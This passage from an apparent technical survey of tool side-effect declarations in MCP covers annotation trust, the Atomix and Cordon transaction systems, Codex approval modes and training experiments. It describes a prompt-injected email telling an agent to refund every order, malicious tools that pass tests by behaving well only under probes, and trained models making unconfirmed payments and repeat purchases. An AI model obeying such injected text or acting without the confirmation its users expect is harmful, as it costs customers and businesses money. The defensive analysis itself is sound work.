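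The last row of the table shows how much depends on the declaration. A separate experiment introduced one kind of mistake at a time, with 200 runs for each. Adapters that named too few resources led to 66 conflicts between agents. A wrong effect class let 17 irreversible effects out, and missing compensation code let out 35, though Atomix raised an alert about those. Naming too many resources caused no violations and only made agents wait for each other more. An adapter's author who isn't sure which resources a call touches should therefore name too many rather than too few.

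*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach to anything that leaves the user's own system. It requires each tool to have a specification listing what the tool reads and writes, its outside effects and the approvals it needs. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a temporary copy of the workspace and queues messages and other outside actions. It also tracks which results the agent derived from which others. At the end it checks the task as a whole, then either applies the file changes and releases the queue, or discards both.

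The check on the whole task is meant to catch problems that no single call reveals. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, but the message may contain the key. Cordon can stop the message because its records connect it to the logs, even if the summary no longer reproduces the key exactly.

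Queuing every outside action is safer than Atomix's approach but rules out some tasks. If a charge waits in the queue, the agent can't put a payment identifier in an order within the same transaction, because no payment exists yet. A tool that offers a read-only quote or a dry run would reduce the problem, since the agent could plan with real prices.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files, and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a commercial agent product. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Methods modelled on existing defences, such as rules for individual tools and output filters, stopped 14 in time and detected 5 afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the workflows and Cordon. Every workflow led to a harmful effect, so the result shows little about false alarms. On ordinary tasks,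 the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, and 100% with or without it on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Another test measured how well Cordon undoes local work, using five scripted failures run three times each. Cordon restored the files completely in all 15 runs, with a median time of about 4 milliseconds. A standard Git restore typically left 73 differences, and none of those runs could continue. This result covers only files that Cordon controls. If Cordon can't observe a tool's effects, it refuses the call or records that the call went beyond its control.

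| | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody must declare | Resources, idempotency key, effect class, compensation | Reads, writes, outside effects, required approvals |
| Reversible calls to outside services | Run at once; compensated on abort | Wait until the whole task passes the check |
| Emails and similar actions | Wait until commit | Wait until commit |
| After a crash | Repeats recognised within one program; tested only with small unit tests | Doesn't resend a dispatched action unless evidence shows it never completed |
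| Two irreversible actions, the second of which fails | Reports a partial commit | Records the state for review or compensation |

Trofimov and Novikov judge, based on each system's stated aims, that Atomix fully addresses residue, premature effects and contamination and partly addresses several other anomalies, while Cordon fully addresses residue and partly addresses premature effects. Neither system can prevent phantoms, and both handle duplicates only if the tools accept idempotency keys or are already idempotent.

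Neither system gets the descriptions it needs from the tool provider through MCP. With Atomix, for example, a developer who connects a third party's booking tool has to work out whether cancelling a booking refunds the money, charges a fee or does nothing. The developer of another client has to do the same and may reach a different answer.

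## How far a declaration can be trusted

If tool providers published accurate descriptions, developers would no longer have to work them out, but they would depend on strangers who may be careless or dishonest, or may have changed the tool since describing it. Nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) checks a tool's annotations against its behaviour. The protocol's designers argued about this before they adopted the annotations.

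### An objection from a co-creator of MCP

Basil Hosmer wrote the proposal for the annotations, according to Dumbris. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, objected while reviewing it. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

A false label is most dangerous when it makes a client less careful. Clients use readOnlyHint mainly to skip confirmations, so an attacker who wants to delete a user's files unnoticed can set it to true on the tool that deletes them.

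Hosmer went further than Spahr-Summers, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, but especially those about how a tool operates. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations describes titles as less of a risk, because the worst result is a bad display name. That seems right for a list of tools, but if the client shows the title in an approval dialog, a refund tool titled "Look up a charge" could mislead a user into approving a refund.

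As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol treats every annotation field as only a hint, which clients must distrust unless they have grounds for trusting the server. The protocol doesn't specify how much weight a hint should carry, so each client has to decide. The documentation for the protocol's C# library is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Under both rules, the client has to work out which servers to trust.

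The compromise protects better against lies than against mistakes. A company can reasonably trust its own internal server not to deceive it, but an engineer may still have mislabelled a tool. How much such mistakes matter depends on what the client does with the label. Let *p* be the probability that a call to a tool labelled read-only makes a harmful change, *H* the harm from that change, and *c* the burden of interrupting the user, measured on the same scale. If the user would always catch the mistake, skipping the confirmation is worthwhile only when *pH* < *c*.

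Suppose an interruption costs the shop 50 cents. For a mistaken charge of $240, *p* has to be below about 0.2%, or one in 480. For an unwanted $2 credit report, it can be as high as 25%. So a label that is reliable enough for small risks can be useless for large ones. The calculation covers only honest errors. An attacker chooses the label, so the average accuracy of other people's labels doesn't protect the shop.

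### Hints and contracts

By March 2026 the maintainers had a general answer to Spahr-Summers. They argue that if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract rather than a hint, and that a contract belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, for example, they recommend network controls or a sandbox.

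The shop can mark its tool for looking up charges as read-only by setting readOnlyHint to true, but that is only a hint. If the tool uses a key that the payment company accepts only for reading, the restriction is a contract, because the company will refuse any charge made with that key, regardless of the tool's label or what the model tries to do. Some arrangements combine the two, as when Kubernetes enforces a rule about dry runs but relies on webhook developers to declare side effects accurately.

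By the maintainers' own test, readOnlyHint seems to need to be a contract rather than a hint, because skipping a confirmation is safe only if the label is true. They accept in their post that the hint is useless for this purpose when it comes from an untrusted server. The argument for keeping it a hint is that mistakes in many decisions do little harm, and that a client can combine the hint with other evidence, such as who runs the server. The April 2026 charter of Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group still lists how annotations should interact with trust, security and human oversight as an open question.

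### How often providers fill in the labels

On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Of its 18,688 distinct servers, 9,234 had a remote address. They asked each of these for its list of tools, without calling any tools, and 4,838 servers returned at least one. Of the 98,291 tools returned, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints and 61.7% had all four.

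One publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, accounted for 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and every one of them had all four hints. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

Trofimov and Novikov warn that a label's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose it. The most common combination in the census was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, on 39.9% of tools. Without the publisher pipeworx-io, that share drops to 7.3%, so the combination comes mostly from one publisher's template. The template could be correct for all 44,227 tools if they are all lookups, but counting labels can't establish that.

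Many of the labels are also meaningless. Providers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but it applies only to tools that aren't read-only, so its value is meaningful for just 12.9% of tools. Providers mark only 3.1% of tools as possibly destructive. Excluding the big publisher barely changes the last two figures.

Trofimov and Novikov never called the tools, so they can't say whether a tool labelled read-only writes something. A tool may also be safer than its labels suggest, for example if the service recognises repeated requests without declaring it. They conclude that measuring either mismatch would require studying the implementations.

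Two smaller counts gave lower figures. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, connected a simple client to 100 popular servers from GitHub and read their tool definitions. All 1,856 tools had a description, but only 325 had annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own computers. Only 195 started.

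| Study | Servers | Tools | Tools with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote, in the official registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | Remote, in the official registry | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | Local, drawn at random from the official registry | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | Popular on GitHub | 1,856 | 17.5% |

In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. This suggests that providers decide whether to use annotations for a whole server at once. The hints can still differ between tools on the same server. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 76.7% of the servers that had several tools and used hints had more than one combination of hints.

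Afsar also measured 24 hand-picked servers, including the protocol's reference servers, and found that 41.5% of their tools were unlabelled, against 58.8% in the random draw. Afsar therefore warns against judging the whole ecosystem by its best-known servers. But the low figure from Shi, Fu and colleagues shows that popular servers aren't necessarily well labelled.

### How often declarations are wrong

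A different team, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools are supposed to do with what their code does. They built an automatic checker and ran it on 2,214 servers written in Python:

1. For each tool, a program extracts the name, the list of arguments and the description. It also collects the function that the tool runs, any helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests.
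2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers two opposite questions about this material. One asks whether the description is consistent with the code, the other whether it is inconsistent.
3. If the two answers differ, a third prompt has the model weigh both explanations and decide.

The checker asks opposite questions because wording sways the model's answers. On 400 tools that people checked by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With the third step, the checker found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

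The checker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the rate was 11.2%. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all flagged tools.

The true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher. Shi, Zhang and colleagues drew half of their 400 test tools from those the checker had flagged, although it flagged only about a tenth of all tools, so the 97% overstates its performance. Among the 200 test tools that the checker had passed, people found five mismatches, or 2.5%. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, the checker missed about 380 mismatches, in addition to the roughly 1,830 it correctly flagged. About 13% of tools with a description would then have a mismatch, and the checker would have caught about 83% of them. These estimates are rough because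 they rely on only five missed cases.

About a quarter of the flagged tools (24.8%) were classified mainly as having undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. The most common problem, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the tool did, which can also be dangerous. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking the user for approval, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as running database queries "safely" but executed any query and saved the changes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues noted undeclared changes in both cases, but they counted each tool under one main type, so 24.8% probably understates how many tools had hidden effects.

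This study compared tools' code with their names, arguments and descriptions, not with their hints. A tool with a vague description can have correct hints, and a tool with a precise description can have an incorrect readOnlyHint copied from another tool. The 9.93% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of wrong hints, though it suggests that many providers don't keep what they publish consistent with their code.

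*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often hints are wrong. It sampled destructive tools from the official registry and paired each with 41 open-source client applications and toolkits. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive and its server had no confirmation step of its own. Adding destructive tools that the automatic search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

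Some of these labels may be correct under a literal reading of MCP's schema, which allows a provider to set destructiveHint to false on an email tool. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, so their 5.4% would include such a tool. The figure is better read as the share of cases in which a client relying on the label would skip a confirmation prompt the user might have wanted.

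It is also the reverse of the number a client needs. Yao and colleagues counted reassuring labels among destructive tools, but a client sees the label and needs to know how likely the tool is to be destructive. Suppose a catalogue of 1,000 tools includes 200 destructive ones, and that 5% of those and half of the 800 harmless tools have reassuring labels. Of the 410 reassuring labels, 10, or 2.4%, are then wrong. If each wrong label led to a harmful call, that rate would be acceptable for the $2 credit report but about twelve times too high for the $240 charge.

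### Google Web Accelerator

Honest mislabelling caused harm over HTTP long before MCP. In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a browser add-on that made pages seem to load faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. It used GET requests, which HTTP classes as safe, but some web applications used ordinary links for actions such as deleting an item, so fetching the link deleted the item. The software company 37signals, which ran an online organiser called Backpack, warned other developers that the add-on was in effect clicking every link on a page. It also bypassed the "Are you sure?" pop-ups, which ran only when a person clicked.

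The developers used GET for "delete" links without meaning to deceive anyone. The applications were at fault under the HTTP standard of 1999, which already advised against using GET for anything except retrieval. But the links had worked well enough because people clicked on "delete" only when they meant it. The wrong label did no harm until software started to act on it and users lost their data.

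The same could happen to MCP's hints. While few clients act on readOnlyHint, a provider who sets it incorrectly hears no complaints, so the error remains. The first widely used client to run every "read-only" tool without asking would then expose its users to these errors.

### Credentials and sandboxes

Each of the four hints has some mechanism that could make the reassuring value true by force.

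| Declaration | What can enforce it | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint is true | A credential without permission to write | Service owner |
| destructiveHint is false | Permission to add records but not to change or delete them, or storage that keeps every version | Service owner |
| idempotentHint is true | A service that recognises repeated requests, for example by an idempotency key | Service owner |
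| openWorldHint is false | Network rules that block outside connections | Whoever runs the server |

The first three depend on the service owner, so a third party that wraps the owner's interface can't supply them unless the owner offers them.

A credential that can't write is the strongest of these for read-only tools, because it restricts every call, including those nobody thought to test. It works only if the tool has no other way to make changes. If the shop's MCP server also stores a key that can charge cards, a bug could make the lookup tool use that key. Running the lookup tool in a separate server that holds only the read-only key avoids this.

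Permission checks in the server's own code are weaker. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how MCP servers identify their callers, describes servers that establish authorisation once, store it, and reuse it for later calls without checking who is making them. A reviewer who finds authorisation code in a server therefore can't conclude that it limits each call. Even a perfect read-only credential doesn't stop an agent from running up a bill with paid lookups, or from reading a private message and passing it to another tool that can send it out. The March post makes a similar point about an email search tool, whose safety depends on which other tools the agent has.

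A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, such as files and network addresses. It suits a server that runs on the user's own computer. For example, a user could let a PDF converter read one folder and block its access to the network. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a tool whose description promised local conversion but whose code uploaded the document. This sandbox would block such an upload.

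Sandboxes are less useful when the side effect happens in another company's system. The charging tool has to contact the payment company, and a rule that allows the connection will usually allow refunds as well as lookups. A user also can't sandbox a server that runs on someone else's machine. On 22 August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely, according to Afsar.

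### Tests and code analysis

A tester can check idempotentHint by sending the same call twice to a test copy of the service and comparing the state after each call. To check readOnlyHint, the tester can make one call and compare the state before and after it. A change the label rules out disproves it, but passing tests can't prove it, because the label covers every permitted call.

Tests that find no unwanted changes put an upper bound on how often a tool makes them. If a tool makes an unwanted change on a fraction *q* of calls, the chance that *n* independent test calls all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After 300 clean tests, *q* is below 1% with 95% confidence. An agent that makes 10,000 calls could still cause almost 100 unwanted changes. This bound also assumes that the test calls resemble the real ones. A cleanup tool that deletes files only when the disk is nearly full would pass every test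 on an empty disk.

Someone who writes a malicious tool can also make it behave well during tests. *ProbeID* (2026) presents a method for recognising a tool by its behaviour. In one experiment, test calls in a sandbox distinguished the original tools from impostors with identical definitions, including for a tool that stored data and one that required a password-like token. But those impostors treated test calls like any others. An impostor that rejected all the test tokens and accepted only a secret known to the attacker would have matched the original on every test.

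Code analysis can find behaviour that no test triggered, but it can also miss problems. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares automated code analysis with running servers in a monitored sandbox, using a public set of deliberately vulnerable servers. The code analysis missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, all of which the sandbox identified.

General security scanners search for insecure code, so they can miss a secure function that does something its description leaves out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the 197 tools that people had confirmed as mismatched. Semgrep flagged 5 of them and Bandit 34, while the researchers' own checker flagged 192.

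Analysis of the tool's code also doesn't cover the outside services the tool calls. A reviewer can see that the charging tool forwards an idempotency key to the payment company, but not how long the company keeps the key. And if the provider runs the server, the published code may differ from the code that handles the call.

### Directory review and legal liability

The operator of a tool directory can check labels before listing a tool. In late 2025, Anthropic required servers in its directory of third-party tools to supply the applicable annotations, and OpenAI required accurate labels on the tools of apps submitted to its ChatGPT directory. Both companies revise these rules, so current requirements may differ.

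A mandatory label has one advantage over an optional one, which is that the provider has had to consider the question and can lose the listing by answering it carelessly. How far a reviewed label can be trusted depends on what the reviewer checked. Checking only that the fields exist isn't enough, because the census showed that labels can be present but inaccurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that directories ask for evidence that a tool's description matches its code, show users which side effects a tool declares, and reject clear mismatches.

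A listing in the official registry does not replace such a review. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the registry, and 150 failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials.

Approval also covers only the version that was reviewed. The provider of a remote server can change its code the next day without changing the tool's definition. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for about 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. Some of the others may not have changed their code either, but the low figure means that a directory can't rely on a new description as a sign of new code. It would have to repeat the review at intervals or whenever the code changes.

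A contract can make a provider liable for a wrong declaration. The shop's agreement with the payment company, for example, could require the company to cover the loss if a tool it labels idempotent charges a customer twice. That gives the company a reason to label the tool carefully, but it doesn't stop the second charge if the label is wrong. Liability also helps only if the shop can identify the provider and the provider can pay. If the shop installs a free server under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence, it gets the software "as is" and the licence disclaims liability.

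Without a specific clause, a provider could also point out that MCP calls annotations hints and doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Courts in different countries may treat that argument differently. In any case, the shop would have to show which annotation it relied on. A server can return different annotations each time a client asks for its tools, so the client should save the tool's definition with the record of every charge.

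## How clients and models use the declarations

Even an accurate label has no effect until a client or a model acts on it. In MCP, the client is better placed than the model to act on labels, because it receives them with the list of tools and decides whether to send each call.

### The decision behind each hint

Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations pairs each hint with a decision a client could base on it. The shop's tools in the last column are invented.

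| Hint | When the client decides | Decision | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint is true | Before the call | Skip the confirmation | Look up a charge |
| destructiveHint is true | Before the call | Show a warning | Purge old customer records |
| idempotentHint is true | After a call has failed | Send the call again | Set the delivery date of order 1042 |
| openWorldHint is true | After the result arrives | Treat the text as untrusted | Read a customer's email |

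Confirmation prompts are the most common use of the declarations, according to the post. As an example of the last row, suppose a customer's email contains hidden text that tells the agent to refund every order. Once the agent has read the email, the client could treat the session as tainted and ask before every later write, including those it would normally allow without asking. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, but a person would see the refund before it happened.

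The hints cover only part of this risk. The post refers to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. In one demonstration, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an article on a blog about OpenAI's Codex, points out that none of the four hints marks access to private data. A tool that reads passwords from local files could truthfully have readOnlyHint set to true and openWorldHint set to false.

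In March, most clients treated every installed server as trusted. They would handle a company's own server the same way as one that an employee had found online.

### Approval rules in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's widely used coding agent, turns tool labels into rules. Its sandbox limits what commands can reach on the user's machine, and its approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting. Approval matters more for tools that act in another company's system, because the sandbox can't limit what they do there.

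According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool annotated as destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only. This is the more cautious of the two readings of MCP's schema described earlier. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) added the rule to the code on 20 February. Since then, the read-only and open-world hints have mattered only when the destructive hint is false.

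The next step came on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI's developers merged a new approval mode for connected apps, called "writes". Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) describes it from the code change, and compares it with the two older modes:

- In "prompt" mode, Codex asks before every call.
- In "auto" mode, it asks only about calls whose labels indicate a risk.
- In "writes" mode, it runs tools with a read-only label and asks about all others, including those without labels.

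Daniel Vaughan is less clear about unlabelled tools in auto mode. He writes in one passage that Codex falls back on MCP's pessimistic defaults, which treat an unlabelled tool as destructive, but his comparison table shows auto mode running unlabelled tools without asking. If the table is right, an unlabelled refund tool would run without approval. A user who relies on auto mode can test this with a harmless unlabelled tool.

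The modes also differ in how long an approval lasts. In auto mode, a user can allow a tool for the rest of the session. Codex stores that approval under the server, connector and tool name, but not the arguments, so a user who approves a $20 refund may also have approved a $2,400 refund made an hour later. Writes mode removes this option and asks for approval before each write.

Codex can also use labels to block tools outright. By April 2026, a user could turn off all of an app's tools labelled destructive, or all those labelled open-world. This suits automated runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. The destructive setting does not block a tool whose provider labelled it additive, such as the shop's email tool.

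Daniel Vaughan contrasts Codex with two other coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model assesses the risk of a call, and Google's Gemini CLI has a planning mode that writes proposed changes to a file for review. He takes both descriptions from general comparison articles, so they are weaker evidence than his account of Codex.

### GitHub's read-only mode

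GitHub's MCP server lets a user ask for a read-only mode. The March post mentions it in connection with a feature that the maintainers found missing from clients, the ability to filter tools by their labels. No MCP client offered such a filter at the time, and none showed the labels in its approval prompts. The maintainers called GitHub's mode the closest equivalent in actual use and reported that about 17% of users had turned it on. (Codex's blocking switches, documented a month later, come close to such a filter.)

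The figure suggests that about one user in six will give up all writes for safety or simplicity. It's a rough guide, because the post doesn't state the period measured or how GitHub counted users. It also doesn't separate the other 83% into those who need to write and those who never noticed the setting.

MCP users disagree about confirmation prompts. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see the prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want more labels than MCP has.

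### Forty tool calls

Suppose the shop's agent works through a batch of customer complaints and makes 40 tool calls. Thirty look up orders, charges and emails, and the other ten change something. How often the agent interrupts the user depends on the client's rule and on how many providers have labelled their tools.

| Client's rule | Labels | Prompts for lookups | Prompts for changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
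| Ask about every call | Any | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ask unless read-only | None | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ask unless read-only | Missing on the mail server, which handles 12 lookups | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Ask unless read-only | On every tool | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask once per tool that makes changes | On every tool; four tools make the ten changes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Offer only read-only tools | On every tool | 0 | The changes can't happen | 0 |

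The third row is realistic because, in the random sample of servers described earlier, providers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. One unlabelled server more than doubles the number of prompts. At the earlier figure of 50 cents per interruption, complete labels save the shop $15 on this task.

Fewer prompts may also improve users' answers to them. A user who sees ten prompts, all for real changes, has more reason to read each one than a user who sees forty, thirty of them for lookups. Neither the post nor the Codex documentation includes a measurement of this, so it is a plausible guess.

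### One wrong read-only label

Now suppose the provider of the refund tool copied its labels from the lookup tool, so readOnlyHint is true. The agent misreads a complaint and refunds $240 to a customer who only wanted a different size. Because of the wrong label, the client runs the refund as it does the lookups, without prompting the user, who could otherwise have refused it. The user sees nine prompts instead of ten and has no reason to notice the missing one.

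At 50 cents a prompt, the refund costs as much as the lookup prompts that the labels save in 16 tasks of this size.

Codex would catch the mistake only if the provider had also set destructiveHint to true. A provider who follows the schema literally would set it to false, as with the charge, and Codex in writes mode would then run the refund without asking.

Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (2026) warns that the mode relies on the server's label without checking it, and recommends adding a list of approved servers, an automated reviewer and a sandbox. The reviewer and the sandbox do little when the server wrongly labels a tool read-only. The reviewer is a second model that can stand in for the user, but OpenAI explains that it evaluates only actions that already need approval, so neither the reviewer nor the user is asked to approve the refund. The sandbox can't block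 a refund at the payment company. Vetting the server could help, and so could a credential that the payment company doesn't accept for refunds.

### Retries

The Codex rules above use three of the four hints. Daniel Vaughan says Codex supports all four, but none of the approval decisions he describes use idempotentHint. That hint matters later, in deciding whether to retry a failed call.

Li found that a client caused harm when it retried calls without telling the model. A client could avoid much of this harm by checking idempotentHint before retrying. The hint defaults to false, so the client would not retry unlabelled writes.

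Retrying also depends on the idempotency label, which people find hard to set. In his checklist for server authors, Vaughan marks a tool that deletes a user as not idempotent, reasoning that "Deleting twice is not the same as deleting once". By MCP's definition the tool normally is idempotent, since the second deletion changes nothing further. He also marks a tool that sends a webhook, an automatic message from one system to another, as idempotent. That is true only if the receiver ignores duplicates. If a webhook reports a new order and the receiver ships a parcel for each message, a retry causes a second shipment.

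### What the model sees

The labels reach the client as separate fields in the tool's definition. The client builds the text that the model reads and can leave the labels out. In the EffectWorld simulation, the model by default sees only each tool's name, description and parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the annotations often never reached the first models they trained.

A label hidden from the model can still control whether the client prompts the user, but it can't affect the model's plan. If the model can't see a label saying that a charge is not idempotent, it has to infer this from the word "charge" or from the description. This is easier for a charge than for a tool called sync_records. A provider who wants the model to know something should therefore put it in the description as well as in the labels.

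### Training small models on tools with declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether small models can learn to act on what tools do. A program replays each run against the effects that EffectWorld's tools declare, so it can score a model without a human or a second model as judge. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, gives the required facts in its answer, changes nothing else, and follows the rules given earlier for writes and destructive calls. The agent must also not repeat a write that isn't idempotent.

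Kovalenko and Redchych mainly studied Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on worked examples from an invented office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, mixed with public data on tool use. In a second version of the training, they wrote each tool's effect and idempotence into its description and gave the office tools different names in a third of the office examples. They changed the names to stop the model from linking the habit of asking to particular names.

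They then tested the models on three sets of tasks. One resembled the training tasks, one added new kinds of office task and unrelated tools, and one used an online shop whose tools never appeared in training.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained, effects hidden | Trained, effects in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar office tasks | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| Success on the harder office set | 52% | 82% | 81% |
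| Success in the online shop | 74% | 83% | 84% |
| Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation, in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 | 19 |

Training raised success in every case, and the trained models wrote less than half as much text per task. Two further model families, Phi-4 and Falcon3, also improved. These gains are better evidence for the value of good examples than for the value of declarations. The declarations helped to generate and check the examples, but no model had similar training without declarations for comparison.

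The last row is less encouraging. On familiar tasks, the untrained model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks, and training eliminated these violations. In the shop, however, training made the problem worse. The model had learned to ask before using certain office tools, but it did not apply this habit to payments or refunds. In one example, a trained model properly asked for confirmation, bought the item, and then bought it twice more when the user complained about the wording of its answer.

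Showing the effects reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, and the fall in violations per task was not statistically significant. The share of purchase tasks that the model completed after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two sets of alternative names were too few. Because they added the effects and the new names together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They also report no test that showed the effects to the untrained model, which was the most careful of the three in the shop.

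A model trained to prefer correct actions over wrong ones was more cautious, making only 5 unconfirmed calls in the shop, but its success rate there fell to 67%.

The environment also made the task easier in some ways. The simulated user confirmed every proposal it recognised, even one to act on the wrong person's email, and the tools did not time out. The results therefore concern asking permission and provide little evidence about recovery from an unknown outcome. All the models had at most four billion parameters, so a much larger model might use the same descriptions better.

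### Changing only the interface

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) changed only what the tool's interface offered and kept the task, service, fault and model the same. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, all far more capable than those in EffectWorld.

The experiment rests on a definition of when an interface leaves an agent stuck. Let *h* and *h′* be two histories, such as "the charge went through" and "the charge never ran". Let Γ(*h*) be what the interface shows the agent, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of safe next actions. The interface is ambiguous if

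Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅.

The first condition resembles Li's observation-equivalence. The second is that no single action is safe in both histories. After the timeout, the agent should create the order if the customer has paid and charge the card if not. A status lookup removes the ambiguity by making Γ(*h*) and Γ(*h′*) differ, and an idempotency key removes it by making one action safe in both histories. A label such as idempotentHint does neither, though it can discourage a blind retry. If the task lets the agent stop and ask someone, that action is safe in both histories, and the ambiguity causes a delay rather than a financial loss.

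Each row below compares matched runs with and without the feature.

| What the interface added | Fault | Result, averaged over three models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to resume a call | Connection interrupted | Recovery up 100 points | 100 to 100 |
| Stored progress | Agent's software loses its memory of the call | Recovery up 100 points | 100 to 100 |
| Effect rules, including idempotency | Write succeeds, reply lost | Duplicates down 56.9 points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
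| Stronger effect rules, including conditions on writes | Data or permissions change before the write | Unsafe writes down 50.0 points | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| A check of the final state | Tool reports the wrong outcome | Wrong final claims down 27.8 points | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The first two results follow almost directly from the design, because an agent can't resume a call if the interface has no way to do so. The next two are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of better descriptions, because the stronger interfaces also refused stale writes and recognised repeated ones. They tested contracts, while EffectWorld's descriptions were hints. The difference in results fits that distinction, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

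The final check comes closest to testing the effect of information alone, and its effect varied the most between models. It reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, which already reported uncertain outcomes cautiously. GPT also gained less from protection against duplicates. Providers can't assume that every agent calling their tools will be as careful as GPT.

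Wang built the faults to occur where each feature should help, so the percentages don't measure how much a working service would gain overall. Most of the services were simulated. In a smaller test with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe writes, and the stronger ones produced none.

Wang also measured how much of a model's input tool definitions take up, which matters if clients are to pass on more of what providers declare. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Wang cites, the definitions in a typical setup with several servers take up about 55,000 tokens, the units of text a model reads. Wang compared showing every definition at once with showing short summaries and loading the full definition when the model needed it. In catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools, the second method used about 4,000 fewer tokens on average, and the models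 found the right tool just as often. A client could use the same method to show a tool's effects, its deadline for cancellation and its idempotency rules when the model is about to call it.

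## Who should define a safe partial state

Before a client can show a model the deadline for cancelling a call, somebody has to set that deadline and decide what happens when it passes. In the shop's sale, somebody also has to decide which of the six partial states are tolerable. The payment company could decide, since it runs the system that holds the charge, but so could the shop, the client's developer, the customer, the model or a standards body.

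### What must hold, for how long and for whom

A partial state is safe if an agent can leave work in it for a stated time without unacceptable harm. For each task, somebody has to state what must remain true in the meantime, how long the state may last and who must be protected. The table does this roughly for the sale, with invented judgements in the last column.

| What has taken effect | Who bears the harm | When it becomes serious |
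|---|---|---|
| Charge | Customer, who has paid for nothing | After a day or so |
| Order | Shop, which will ship an unpaid jacket | When the parcel leaves |
| Email | Customer, who expects a jacket that isn't coming | As soon as the customer relies on it |
| Charge and order | Customer, who has no confirmation | Perhaps never |
| Charge and email | Customer, who has paid and expects a jacket | On the promised delivery date |
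| Order and email | Shop, which will ship an unpaid jacket | When the parcel leaves |

An order without a payment suits the customer and hurts the shop, so the word "safe" means little until somebody names a party.

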